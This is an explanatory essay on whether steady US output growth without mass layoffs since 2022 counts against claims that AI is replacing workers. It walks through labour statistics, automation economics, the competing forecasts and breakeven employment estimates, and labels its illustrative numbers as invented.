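# Does economic growth without mass job loss count against claims that AI is replacing workers?

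## The dispute and the economics needed to follow it

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, executives and politicians in the United States have argued over whether artificial intelligence is replacing workers. Economists usually speak of displacement, which means that machines do work people once did, whether or not anyone loses a job. The argument is hard to settle because output keeps growing while employers hire and lay off few people. *Why aren't employers hiring right now?* (St. Onge and Antoni, 2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 while employers added about 50,000 jobs a month. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November while unemployment fell to 4.0%. Economists use the term jobless growth when output rises but employment barely does.

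Some analysts see economic growth without mass job loss as a sign of displacement. They argue that a firm whose staff get more done with AI can leave positions unfilled when people quit instead of firing anyone, so the loss takes the form of jobs that are never created. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported the best-known version of this argument. It comes from RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former Commerce Secretary, helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute. The two organizations' researchers counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would have produced, and wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". St. Onge and Antoni, economists at the conservative Heritage Foundation, offer much the same explanation, though they expect new businesses to absorb the workers if governments cut regulation.

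The other camp thinks the job-loss warnings have proved wrong. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), points out that the employment rate of prime-age adults (those aged 25 to 54) remains near its record. Tariffs, the Iran war and other shocks of the period should have pushed employment down, so it is hard to name a favorable shock that could be hiding job losses from AI. *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs*, from ITIF, a think tank that campaigns for faster AI adoption, goes further, citing firms that spent heavily on AI and then added staff.

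Both inferences depend on a counterfactual, an estimate of what employment would have been without AI. For the 1.5 million figure, the researchers made this estimate by extending an old trend line, and they concede that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. Smith's argument needs a counterfactual too, since employment can be high and still be lower than it would have been without AI. Several of the economists Lichtenberg quotes offer an explanation that hardly involves AI. They attribute slow job growth to an ageing population and reduced immigration, which leave fewer people to hire.

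Some economists take a middle position. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, three researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), including a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, judge that AI has probably had only a small effect on total employment so far. They add that it may be creating "pockets of disruption" too small to see in national data. Whether that is plausible depends partly on what national data can detect.

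### How the American figures are made

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for employment data, publishes three surveys that matter here.

The employer survey, also known as the establishment survey, collects employment, hours and earnings data from businesses and government bodies. Its main result is payroll employment, the monthly count of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics redraws the whole sample every year, rotating out about a third of it, and adds newly founded businesses midway through the year. The survey counts jobs, not people, so someone with two jobs can be counted twice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Disentangling the Jobs Report* explains. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so payroll employment does not fall when a freelance illustrator loses all her clients to an image generator.

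The Census Bureau conducts the household survey with a sample of about 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*. The survey covers farm workers and the self-employed, and it is the source of the unemployment rate. That rate is the share of the labour force without work, where the labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Somebody who gives up looking leaves the labour force and is no longer counted as unemployed, so a graduate who cannot find a first job and goes back to university instead does not raise the rate.

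The household survey also records age and occupation, so economists can compare programmers with plumbers. But statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so people who have never worked have no occupation in the data. Unemployment rates by occupation therefore miss many of the young people the displacement camp worries about.

A single month's data from either survey is not very reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the employer survey has a smaller margin of error on monthly changes because its sample is much larger. In April 2019, the employer survey showed a gain of 263,000 jobs, while the household survey showed employment falling by 103,000. Different definitions and ordinary sampling error were enough to produce that gap.

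The third survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, shows the hiring and departures behind the net totals. It counts job openings at the end of each month, and hires and separations during the month. The bureau divides separations into quits, layoffs and a remainder that includes retirements. Imagine a firm with 100 employees, of whom 20 quit or retire each year. If it normally hires 20 replacements but hires only 17 this year, payroll employment and hires both fall by three, while layoffs stay at zero.

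That is a small example of what the displacement camp describes, but it also happens when the firm's sales disappoint, when borrowing becomes expensive, or when too few suitable people apply. None of the three surveys records why a manager decided against filling a post. The turnover survey can distinguish a wave of layoffs from a hiring freeze, but it does not break its results down by occupation, so it cannot show whether hiring fell most in the jobs AI does best.

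### Output, hours and productivity

Much of the argument about growth runs through a single identity. Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and output per hour is labour productivity, measured after inflation. For small changes the growth rates simply add up:

Output growth (2.5%) = productivity growth (2.3%) + growth in hours  
Growth in hours = 2.5% − 2.3% = 0.2%

An economy with those numbers grows at a respectable pace but needs almost no extra hours of work and, if the average working week stays the same, almost no extra workers.

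Employment can also grow while output falls. The Upjohn Institute's *Understanding how productivity and inflation are related during topsy-turvy 2022* describes the first half of 2022, when published figures showed output falling while employers added 2.7 million jobs. This was before ChatGPT existed, so a gap between output growth and job growth is not unique to AI.

The identity is true by definition, so it holds whatever caused the growth. AI might have raised output per hour by 2.3%, leaving firms with little need for more staff. Or the labour force might have almost stopped growing, so hours could rise only 0.2% and any further growth in output had to come from productivity.

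Firms do not adjust their staff at once when demand changes, so the business cycle also affects measured productivity. In a recovery, firms can produce more with the people they have, and measured productivity rises without any new machines. In *Employment, Productivity and the Business Cycle*, the economist J. W. Mason reasons that this should last only a year or two, until staffing catches up with output. Over longer periods, faster productivity growth goes with slower employment growth only if something else limits how much the economy produces. Mason identifies this as the logic behind "robots taking the jobs". If output growth is fixed at 2.5%, each extra percentage point of productivity growth lowers growth in hours worked by a point. But productivity gains can themselves raise output, in which case this calculation overstates the effect on hours.

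### What automation does to the demand for workers

The usual framework for this question comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines.

When machines take over tasks that people used to do, the *displacement effect*, on its own, reduces the need for labour. Automation also makes production cheaper, and this *productivity effect* raises demand for people in the tasks that remain, partly because lower prices attract more customers for the same product and partly because customers spend the money they save on other things. ITIF gives the example that if AI makes routine legal services cheaper, clients have more left over for restaurant meals or home renovations, and those businesses hire. Technology also has a *reinstatement effect* when it creates new tasks that people do better than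 machines. Smith mentions the technicians who kept power looms running and the web designers who found work because of the internet, which also automated much of the work of travel agents.

The legal example also shows why it matters whether a claim is about gross or net job loss. Gross loss counts the jobs that automation removes, while net loss subtracts the jobs that appear elsewhere. Suppose AI removes 300,000 office jobs and the resulting savings pay for 300,000 jobs in restaurants and construction. Gross loss is 300,000 and net loss is zero, so AI has replaced workers without reducing payroll employment. The paralegals who lost their jobs may not be the people hired for the new ones.

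These effects don't necessarily cancel out. Using data on American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before their paper because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity growth had slowed. The historical pattern of new work replacing lost work had therefore become less reliable even before generative AI arrived.

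Much of the disagreement about AI is over the new tasks. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment sorts the debate into "alarmed", "patient" and "excited" camps. The excited camp expects a large economic surplus that raises demand for human-centred work. The alarmed camp fears that AI will carry out whole sequences of tasks from start to finish, and that competition from firms organised around AI will speed up layoffs. The patient camp expects technical limits and slow organisational change to hold back adoption. Smith sees new tasks already in software, where engineers write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what the AI should write, checking it and fitting it into products. That is a reasonable description of the job today, but it is less reassuring about the future, because AI may come to do those tasks as well.

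### When cheaper output means more jobs

Even within one occupation, automation can raise or lower employment. Suppose 1,000 translators each translate 10 pages a day for $400, or $40 a page. AI doubles their speed. If their daily pay stays the same and competition leads them to pass the saving on to customers, the price drops to $20 a page.

| | Before AI | Strong response to price | Weak response to price |
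|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per translator per day | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Price per page | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Pages customers buy per day | 10,000 | 30,000 | 14,000 |
| Translators employed | 1,000 | 1,500 | 700 |

The technology is the same in the last two columns, which differ only in how many pages customers buy. If customers buy exactly 20,000 pages, employment stays at 1,000.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the general rule. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage, and *D(p)* the quantity customers buy at price *p*. Competition makes the price *p* = *w*/*A*, and employment is *L* = *D(p)*/*A*. A 1% rise in *A* therefore cuts both the price and the labour needed per unit by about 1%. The lower price raises sales by ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so employment changes by roughly (ε − 1)%, growing if ε is above 1 and shrinking if it is below 1.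 In the table, the strong response corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.6 and the weak one to about 0.5.

Elasticity can change as an industry matures, and Bessen uses this to explain the history of cotton. During the nineteenth century, output per worker-hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Almost anyone would pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but people buy curtains only once cloth is cheap, so early price cuts opened up many new uses. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted. Production jobs in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though trade caused some of the later losses.

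Commentators often call the job-increasing case the "Jevons paradox", after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The paradox occurs only when ε is above 1, though people sometimes treat it as a law. For most work that AI now speeds up, nobody can be sure in advance whether ε is above 1.

The formula also assumes that a worker is still involved. If AI translates pages without a translator, customers could buy a hundred times as many pages without creating a single translating job. Bessen argues that such complete replacement has been rare, and in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) he expects workers to face disruptive moves between industries more than mass unemployment. His evidence comes from the textile, steel and car industries.

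### What "exposed to AI" means

To look for effects that national totals may not show, researchers compare occupations by AI exposure. This is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. SIEPR, for example, sorts workers into five groups from least to most exposed, using a measure from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

An occupation with a high exposure score may shrink or grow, depending on how easily the automated task separates from the rest of the job and on how customers respond to a lower price. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* distinguishes the task of reading a scan from the job of radiology. Radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent the findings are and sign the report. The United States is short of radiologists ten years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey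 Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, even though American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI imaging products.

Exposure scores, which rate what AI could do, also differ from records of what people do with it. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* compared exposure scores with usage of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found little correlation. Coding dominated the Claude conversations, partly because Claude has a reputation for being good at it, so they are an imperfect measure of AI use at work. Still, if many people in a "highly exposed" group rarely use AI, the group's average will understate any effect on those who use it often.

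## Deciding which claim is being tested

People who say that AI is replacing workers may mean any of four things:

1. AI has already reduced total employment (the *total-employment claim*).
2. AI has already reduced hiring for some groups (the *hiring claim*).
3. AI will cause mass unemployment by a stated date (the *dated claim*).
4. AI will eventually replace most human work (the *eventual-replacement claim*).

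Commentators often treat evidence about one of these claims as if it settled another. Burleigh (2026), in *Apollo chief economist says there's 'zero evidence' AI is killing jobs*, reports the view of Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, alongside a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sløk was talking about jobs lost so far and Amodei about jobs that might be lost by 2030, so both could be right. Burleigh also gives Amodei's figure as half of white-collar jobs, but Amodei had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

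### What each claim implies for 2022 to 2026

If the total-employment claim is true, fewer people had jobs in 2026 than would have had them without AI. Whether anyone could notice depends on the size of the loss. *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that a white-collar collapse would have brought falling wages and growing numbers of unemployed professionals. It cites figures from *The Economist* showing that the United States instead added roughly 3 million white-collar jobs after late 2022. That gain is hard to reconcile with a loss of several million jobs but consistent with a loss of 200,000, because nobody knows whether the gain would otherwise have been 3 million or 3.2 million. Goldman Sachs, which AEI also quotes, expected AI to cut employment in exposed industries by at least 20,000 jobs a month during 2026, partly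 offset by gains elsewhere. A cut of 20,000 a month comes to 240,000 jobs over a year, about 0.15% of American payrolls.

The hiring claim can be true while the national totals look ordinary. If AI led employers to cut the number of young workers in a set of occupations by 6% over three years, from a starting total of one million, the loss would be 60,000 jobs, about as many as American employers added in five weeks during the third quarter of 2026. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026) takes a similar view in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He judges that AI's average effect on the labour market has been very small, but that AI is probably playing some part in the higher unemployment of young graduates. He calls aggregate indicators "poor barometers" of what AI is doing.

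The implications of the dated claim for these years depend on its date. A forecast of mass unemployment by 2026 would already have failed. A forecast of mass unemployment by 2030 is compatible with no change in 2023 or 2024, though one might expect some early signs by late 2026, unless the losses come all at once.

The claim that AI will eventually replace workers implies almost nothing about employment from 2022 to 2026. Machine Learning Times quotes two versions of it, neither of which gives a date. Elon Musk said in 2023 that "there will come a point where no job is needed", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero once powerful enough AI joined the workforce.

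In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that if AI can do everything a person can do, but better, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain. Some jobs could remain even then, because some customers will want a human priest or nurse however good the machine is. But the argument is right about which evidence matters most for eventual replacement, namely whether AI keeps acquiring abilities until it covers the whole human range. Test results are more direct evidence of that than payrolls are. In autumn 2025, leading models matched or beat human experts in roughly half of cases on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks (Nolan 2025). A reader could have raised their estimate of eventual replacement because of that result, even if no jobs had disappeared.

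### Amodei's forecast and its dates

The best-known claim with a timeframe comes from an interview that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published on 28 May 2025. Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. Counting from publication, that period runs from 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030. By early December 2026, six months of it had passed, or about an eighth.

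The unemployment half of the forecast is easy to check. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise from 4% to 10% would add about 10 million to the unemployed. To reach 10% by the end of the forecast window, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month from December 2026 on. The half about entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check because no official series counts them, so researchers have to use workers' ages and occupations as a substitute.

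Amodei also said "could". No unemployment rate in 2030 can refute the literal claim, because something that could have happened may not have. If he had given a probability, readers could at least score him on it. Most people took him to mean that an outcome in this range is likely enough to plan for, and that is probably the most useful reading. On that reading, 5% unemployment in June 2030 would count as a miss.

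Economic growth doesn't count against this forecast, because the forecast includes growth. Amodei described to Axios a world in which the economy grows at 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. If anything, annual growth of 3.4% is far too slow for his scenario. Berger makes the better objection that people who forecast very rapid growth together with mass unemployment don't explain what the extra output would be used for.

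Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 or worse that lasts longer. A spike in unemployment to 10% that faded after two years would prove Amodei's numbers right without contradicting Berger.

Amodei's emphasis has shifted more than once since then. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that he turned to the Jevons paradox on 5 May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. By Bessen's formula, this keeps employment steady only if customers buy ten times as much. Amodei also cautioned that AI is moving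 faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

A month later, in June, he sounded gloomier again, arguing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In the same month Fortune (2026) quoted an essay in which he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and proposed mechanisms such as a universal basic income if AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently. So he has only partly backed down. Lichtenberg suggested that the milder tone in May might reflect new evidence, or might suit a company facing regulators and a Pentagon lawsuit. Either way, a change in what a chief executive emphasizes is weak evidence about the labour market.

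His company's publications are more cautious about timing. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says it cannot confidently forecast AI's capabilities even a few years ahead. The framework plans for unemployment of about 5% and about 10%, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the remaining scenario as "unprecedented unemployment". Anthropic presents these as cases to prepare for and does not assign them probabilities. In September the company outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market. From these, Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, took the possibility that the loss in the title could happen within four years. One in five is less than Amodei's half, but it applies to all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones.

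Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. He did not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment a year later. McCrory and Amodei can both be right only if the surge comes between the summer of 2027 and May 2030.

### How far a calm labour market should change a belief

A *likelihood ratio* makes it possible to compare the effect of the same evidence on different claims. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no help. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the observation counts against the claim. The rule for updating uses odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

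Odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

In this example, the observation is that unemployment stayed below 5% and layoffs stayed rare from late 2022 to late 2026. All the percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| | AI has already cut total employment by 2 million or more | AI will eventually replace most human work |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before looking | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a calm market if the claim is true | 10% | 57% |
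| Chance of a calm market if the claim is false | 60% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Belief afterwards | 7% | 29% |

For the total-employment claim, a belief of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.17 gives odds of 0.07, or a probability of about 7%. The same four years of data lower belief in eventual replacement from 30% to 29%, because a world heading for full automation in 2050 would probably look much the same in 2024 as one that was not.

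The chance of a calm market without large AI losses is only 60% because tariffs, war or high interest rates could have caused a slump anyway. The estimate most worth disputing is the 10% chance of a calm market despite large AI losses. Someone who thinks low immigration would have kept unemployment down even with 2 million jobs gone might put it at 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and belief in the total-employment claim drops only to 18%. Much of the dispute over whether AI has already reduced employment is about this number, which is why the other forces acting on the labour market matter so much.

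The size of the supposed loss matters too. A calm market would be almost as likely with a loss of 200,000 jobs as without it, so the ratio for that claim would be close to 1. The same is true of the hiring claim. For eventual replacement, the 57% is based on the assumption that the change is still distant. A person who expected AI to be doing most human work by 2028 should have expected turmoil by now, so the calm should make that person considerably less confident.

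### Whether the absence of job loss has to count

Some writers think this reasoning is too easy on the pessimists. In *AI and jobs, again*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith complains that the debate can end only with the pessimists winning. If AI takes a great many jobs, they will have won. If it doesn't, some people will still say the losses are about to begin, and he doubts anyone will be able to prove them wrong. They can always find a group of workers doing worse than the rest and present it as the first sign, as he suspects has happened with young graduates.

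Sløk made a more direct argument in May 2026, writing that there was "zero evidence" of job losses because of AI and citing data from the payroll company ADP. According to TechSpot, he based this on a gain of almost 110,000 jobs at private companies in April. He added that many firms were hiring people to implement AI, and that building data centres was raising pay for AI experts.

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay of 9 November 2026 in which the political writer Richard Hanania used evidence from outside the labour market. Hanania noted that global growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, against 3.2% from 2010 to 2019, and that interest rates "look pretty normal". Interest rates depend on what people expect. If investors expected explosive growth, firms would compete to borrow for new projects and households would see less need to save,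 and both would push rates up. Hanania thinks one has to "try really hard" to see any movement towards Amodei's forecast.

The usual reply is that nobody can refute a claim about the future before the date it refers to. In October 2025, after researchers at Yale had found no significant effect of AI on American jobs, Nolan replied that the absence of an effect so far does not rule one out later. The researchers also cautioned that their analysis was not predictive.

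The reply is logically correct, but years without mass job loss can still be evidence against a forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in May 2026 someone gave Amodei's unemployment forecast a 30% chance of coming true. Suppose also that, if it came true, unemployment was equally likely to reach 10% at any point in the four-year window, and that it would not get there otherwise. By December 2026 an eighth of the window has passed, so if unemployment has not reached 10%, the likelihood ratio is 7/8 and the forecast's probability falls to 27%. If unemployment still has not reached that level by May 2028, the probability is 18%. It falls to 10% by May 2029 and to zero a year later.

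That calculation assumes that mass unemployment arrives without warning. In the 2008–09 recession, American unemployment took about eighteen months to climb from 5% to 10%. If an AI shock built up at a similar pace and unemployment had not started rising by December 2026, it could not reach 10% before about June 2028. That would rule out half the window and lower belief to 18% now. A lack of job losses so far is therefore weaker evidence against a prediction that firms will replace staff within weeks than against a prediction of a gradual build-up.

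Smith's complaint is fair against the claim that AI will eventually replace workers. Mass automation would confirm that claim, but no number of years without it could disprove the claim. It could still be true, but it is a poor subject for an argument about payrolls. The complaint is weaker against Amodei, who gave a range and a deadline, though it would regain its force if the deadline kept moving. The Axios article reported a common view that the change would come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year", meaning 2026. In November 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs noted that the feared wave of layoffs had not come, and they expect AI displacement to have a larger impact only after 2027.

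Sløk's evidence doesn't support as strong a claim as he makes. A month's net gain in private jobs combines every firm that grew with every firm that shrank, for any reason, so it is slight evidence against a large fall in total employment and almost none against the hiring claim. Burleigh also reports cases that look like gross loss. The payments company Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023, citing AI, and went from about 4,500 staff to 3,500 by 2024 as people left. American employers linked an estimated 55,000 of 2025's 1.2 million job cuts to AI. Altman suspects that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, so these cases are weak evidence, but they still count. Sløk would have good support for the narrower claim that job losses from AI are small compared with ordinary hiring and firing.

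Hanania's growth figures stop in 2025, before the period Amodei was talking about. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. If they are right, ordinary growth up to 2025 is not evidence that AI is weak. Their argument also counts against Amodei's scenario of 10% growth alongside 20% unemployment, at least on anything like his timetable.

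Interest rates are Hanania's most interesting evidence because, unlike payrolls, they reflect expectations about the future. Normal rates suggest that investors as a group do not expect explosive economic growth soon. They are much weaker evidence about jobs, since AI could replace many workers in an economy growing at 4% without giving investors a particular reason to demand higher rates.

The absence of mass job loss also doesn't distinguish between the main rival views of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that transformative economic effects will take decades and that people will spend more of their working time controlling AI. Their view also implies no mass job loss between 2022 and 2026, so a reader who began undecided between it and eventual replacement should still be roughly undecided.

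### The record of earlier forecasts

Several past forecasts of job loss have proved inaccurate, which affects how much belief a new one deserves before any data come in (the "belief before looking" in the table).

In the late 2000s the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were, or would be within a decade or two, potentially offshorable, meaning that people abroad could do them. He explicitly declined to estimate how many would move, but readers turned his number into a forecast of mass unemployment. People now treat AI exposure scores in much the same way. American unemployment was below 4% in 2019, which contradicts the readers' forecast but not Blinder's estimate. The low rate also doesn't show how many individual jobs did go abroad. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) mentions a report by Anthropic which warns that economists still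 dispute the effects of offshoring years after the fact.

Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was a more definite mistake. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when he gave that advice. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. Altman, who warned in 2025 that automation threatened entry-level work, has said he was "delighted to be wrong" about AI's effect on jobs.

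In software, the forecast of what AI would be able to do has held up much better than the forecast of what would happen to jobs. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer, and Axios reported his view that this would reduce the need for people to do the work. AI now writes much of the code, yet Berger notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the year to October 2026.

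This record is a good reason to start with a low probability for any claim that a large share of jobs will vanish by a given year. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI will eventually replace workers, because that claim is about what happens when AI can do all of a job, and radiologists and programmers kept their jobs while AI did part of their work.

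## Reading output, payrolls and unemployment together

National totals for output, payrolls and unemployment are the natural place to look for evidence that AI has already reduced employment, but for the past two years they have often seemed to conflict.

### The figures from 2022 to November 2026

American output grew by roughly 2.5% to 3% a year from 2022 to 2024 and has been more erratic since. It grew at an annual rate of just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) lists growth of 2.5%, 2.2% and 3.4% for the first three quarters of 2026 in its *GDP Price Index* (2026). Much of the commentary on jobless growth uses the 3.4% figure, but that was a first estimate, which BEA revised to 4.3% on 25 November in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).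 Growth over these four quarters averaged about 2.3%, which is respectable but not a boom.

Job growth slowed much more than output growth did. In the table below, the averages for 2021 and 2023 come from the San Francisco Fed (2024), part of the US central bank. The averages for 2024 and 2025 use the revised annual totals in *US employers add 130k jobs, unemployment rate dips to 4.3* from NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. The last row combines the October report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), *The Employment Situation* (2026), with the revisions of 4 December.

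| Period | Average jobs added per month |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 604,000 |
| 2023 (before later revisions) | 205,000 |
| 2024 | 121,000 |
| 2025 | 15,000 |
| Year to October 2026 | 67,000 |

Job growth was weakest in 2025 and picked up in 2026, even though AI kept improving and spreading throughout. That timing counts against the idea that better AI has been steadily pushing total employment down.

Commentators usually quote a lower average for 2026, 48,000 a month in the year to September. That period includes October 2025, when payrolls fell by 140,000 because government employment dropped by 153,000, largely as federal workers who had accepted resignation offers left. Starting one month later raises the average to the 67,000 in the table. Both figures show a slowdown, but October's drop in government employment lowers the 48,000 average by about 13,000 a month.

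Economists expected 90,000 new jobs in November and got a loss of 6,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). BLS also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, leaving a three-month average of 47,000. Economists quoted in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", since nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak". BLS considers a monthly payroll change statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000, so one month's figure is not enough to tell which of them is right.

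Unemployment was close to 3.8% from early 2022 until 2024. Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) reports that it had reached 4.5% by November 2025 and was back at 4.0% a year later. Layoffs stayed low. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counts 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October, 324,000 fewer than a year earlier. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefit mostly stayed between 200,000 and 260,000 from 2022 to 2025. Claims are a good measure of layoffs but don't show a fall in hiring, because people can't claim for losing a job they never got.

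Hiring is the weak part of the labor market. Employers filled 5.4 million positions in October, or 3.4% of all jobs, compared with more than 4% for most of 2022. People who lose a job therefore take a long time to find another. About 28% of the unemployed have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, and Lichtenberg quotes Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed, who says this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

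Goldman Sachs economists described the combination of solid output and weak hiring as "jobless growth" in October 2025, and the phrase came into common use. They also call the job market "low-hire, low-fire", but both terms describe the pattern without identifying its cause.

### The chart of job openings and share prices

A chart that spread widely online in 2025 plots the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, against the number of job openings. The two lines rise together for about a decade, then separate around the release of ChatGPT, with share prices climbing while openings fall. Many people concluded that companies had learned to grow without hiring.

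Job openings began falling too early for ChatGPT to have started the decline. Batten's *U.S. JOLTS* puts their peak at 12.2 million in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT existed. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that same month, while employers were still working through an extraordinary burst of post-pandemic hiring. Any fall from such an abnormal peak would look alarming, but openings are still above their 2019 level of about 7 million.

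Job openings have also stopped falling. BLS counted 6.5 million in December 2025 and 7.7 million in October 2026, while AI became far more capable. If the chart had reflected a consistent effect of AI on hiring, openings should have kept falling.

There was never much reason to expect share prices and job openings to keep moving together. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, and a handful of technology companies account for much of the index. Job openings cover all employers, including hospitals and school districts. Both series recovered after the 2008–09 recession, which was enough to make them look related for ten years. The scale chosen for each axis also affects how closely the lines match before they diverge. The chart is compatible with AI reducing hiring, but it would look much the same if AI had only raised technology companies' share prices.

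### How many new jobs the economy needs

A gain of 48,000 jobs a month sounds poor because Americans remember a time when the economy needed far more. The relevant benchmark is breakeven employment growth, the number of new jobs a month that keeps the unemployment rate constant. It depends on how quickly the labour force grows:

Breakeven = monthly growth in the labour force × (1 − normal unemployment rate)

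A labour force of 170 million that grows by 1.2% a year gains 170,000 people a month. If the unemployment rate is 4%, employers must add about 163,000 jobs a month to keep it there. If the labour force grows by just 0.1% a year, they need to add about 14,000 a month.

The United States has gone from roughly the first case to the second in three years. The main estimates come from *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, an April 2026 note by Federal Reserve staff economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos. They put the breakeven at 167,000 jobs a month at the end of 2023 and 57,000 at the end of 2025, and project that it will fall to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

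Ageing and lower immigration both slow labour force growth, but lower immigration explains more of the recent slowdown. As the large baby-boom generation retires, a smaller share of adults works or looks for work. In Murray and Vidangos's data, falling participation takes about 0.1 percentage points off labour force growth in 2026. It took off more than 0.4 points in 2010, so this drag isn't new or unusually strong. Population growth added 1.25 points to labour force growth in 2023 but adds only 0.15 in 2026, and that drop accounts for more than nine-tenths of the slowdown. Smaller generations reaching working age explain some of the drop, but a fall this abrupt comes mostly from immigration.

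With the breakeven near zero, a month of job losses is no longer a warning sign. Murray and Vidangos expect payrolls to fall in nearly as many months as they rise, even when the economy is growing at its full potential. Their estimate has a band of about 122,000 jobs on either side, which reflects sampling error in monthly payrolls but not uncertainty about how many immigrants have arrived or left.

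That second uncertainty is large. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou used immigration court records to estimate that 548,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country than entered it in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office had projected 365,000. Lichtenberg gathered further estimates from Bank of America and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.

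| Estimate | Earlier breakeven (jobs per month) | Latest breakeven |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and Vidangos | 167,000 (end of 2023) | 5,000 (end of 2026) |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | 250,000 (2023 peak) | −3,000 (August to December 2025) |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, with participation held constant | 160,000 (2023) | 30,000 (end of 2025) |
| Bank of America | 75,000 (2024) | 20,000 (2026) |
| Oxford Economics | over 200,000 (2022–23) | 50,000 (August 2026) |

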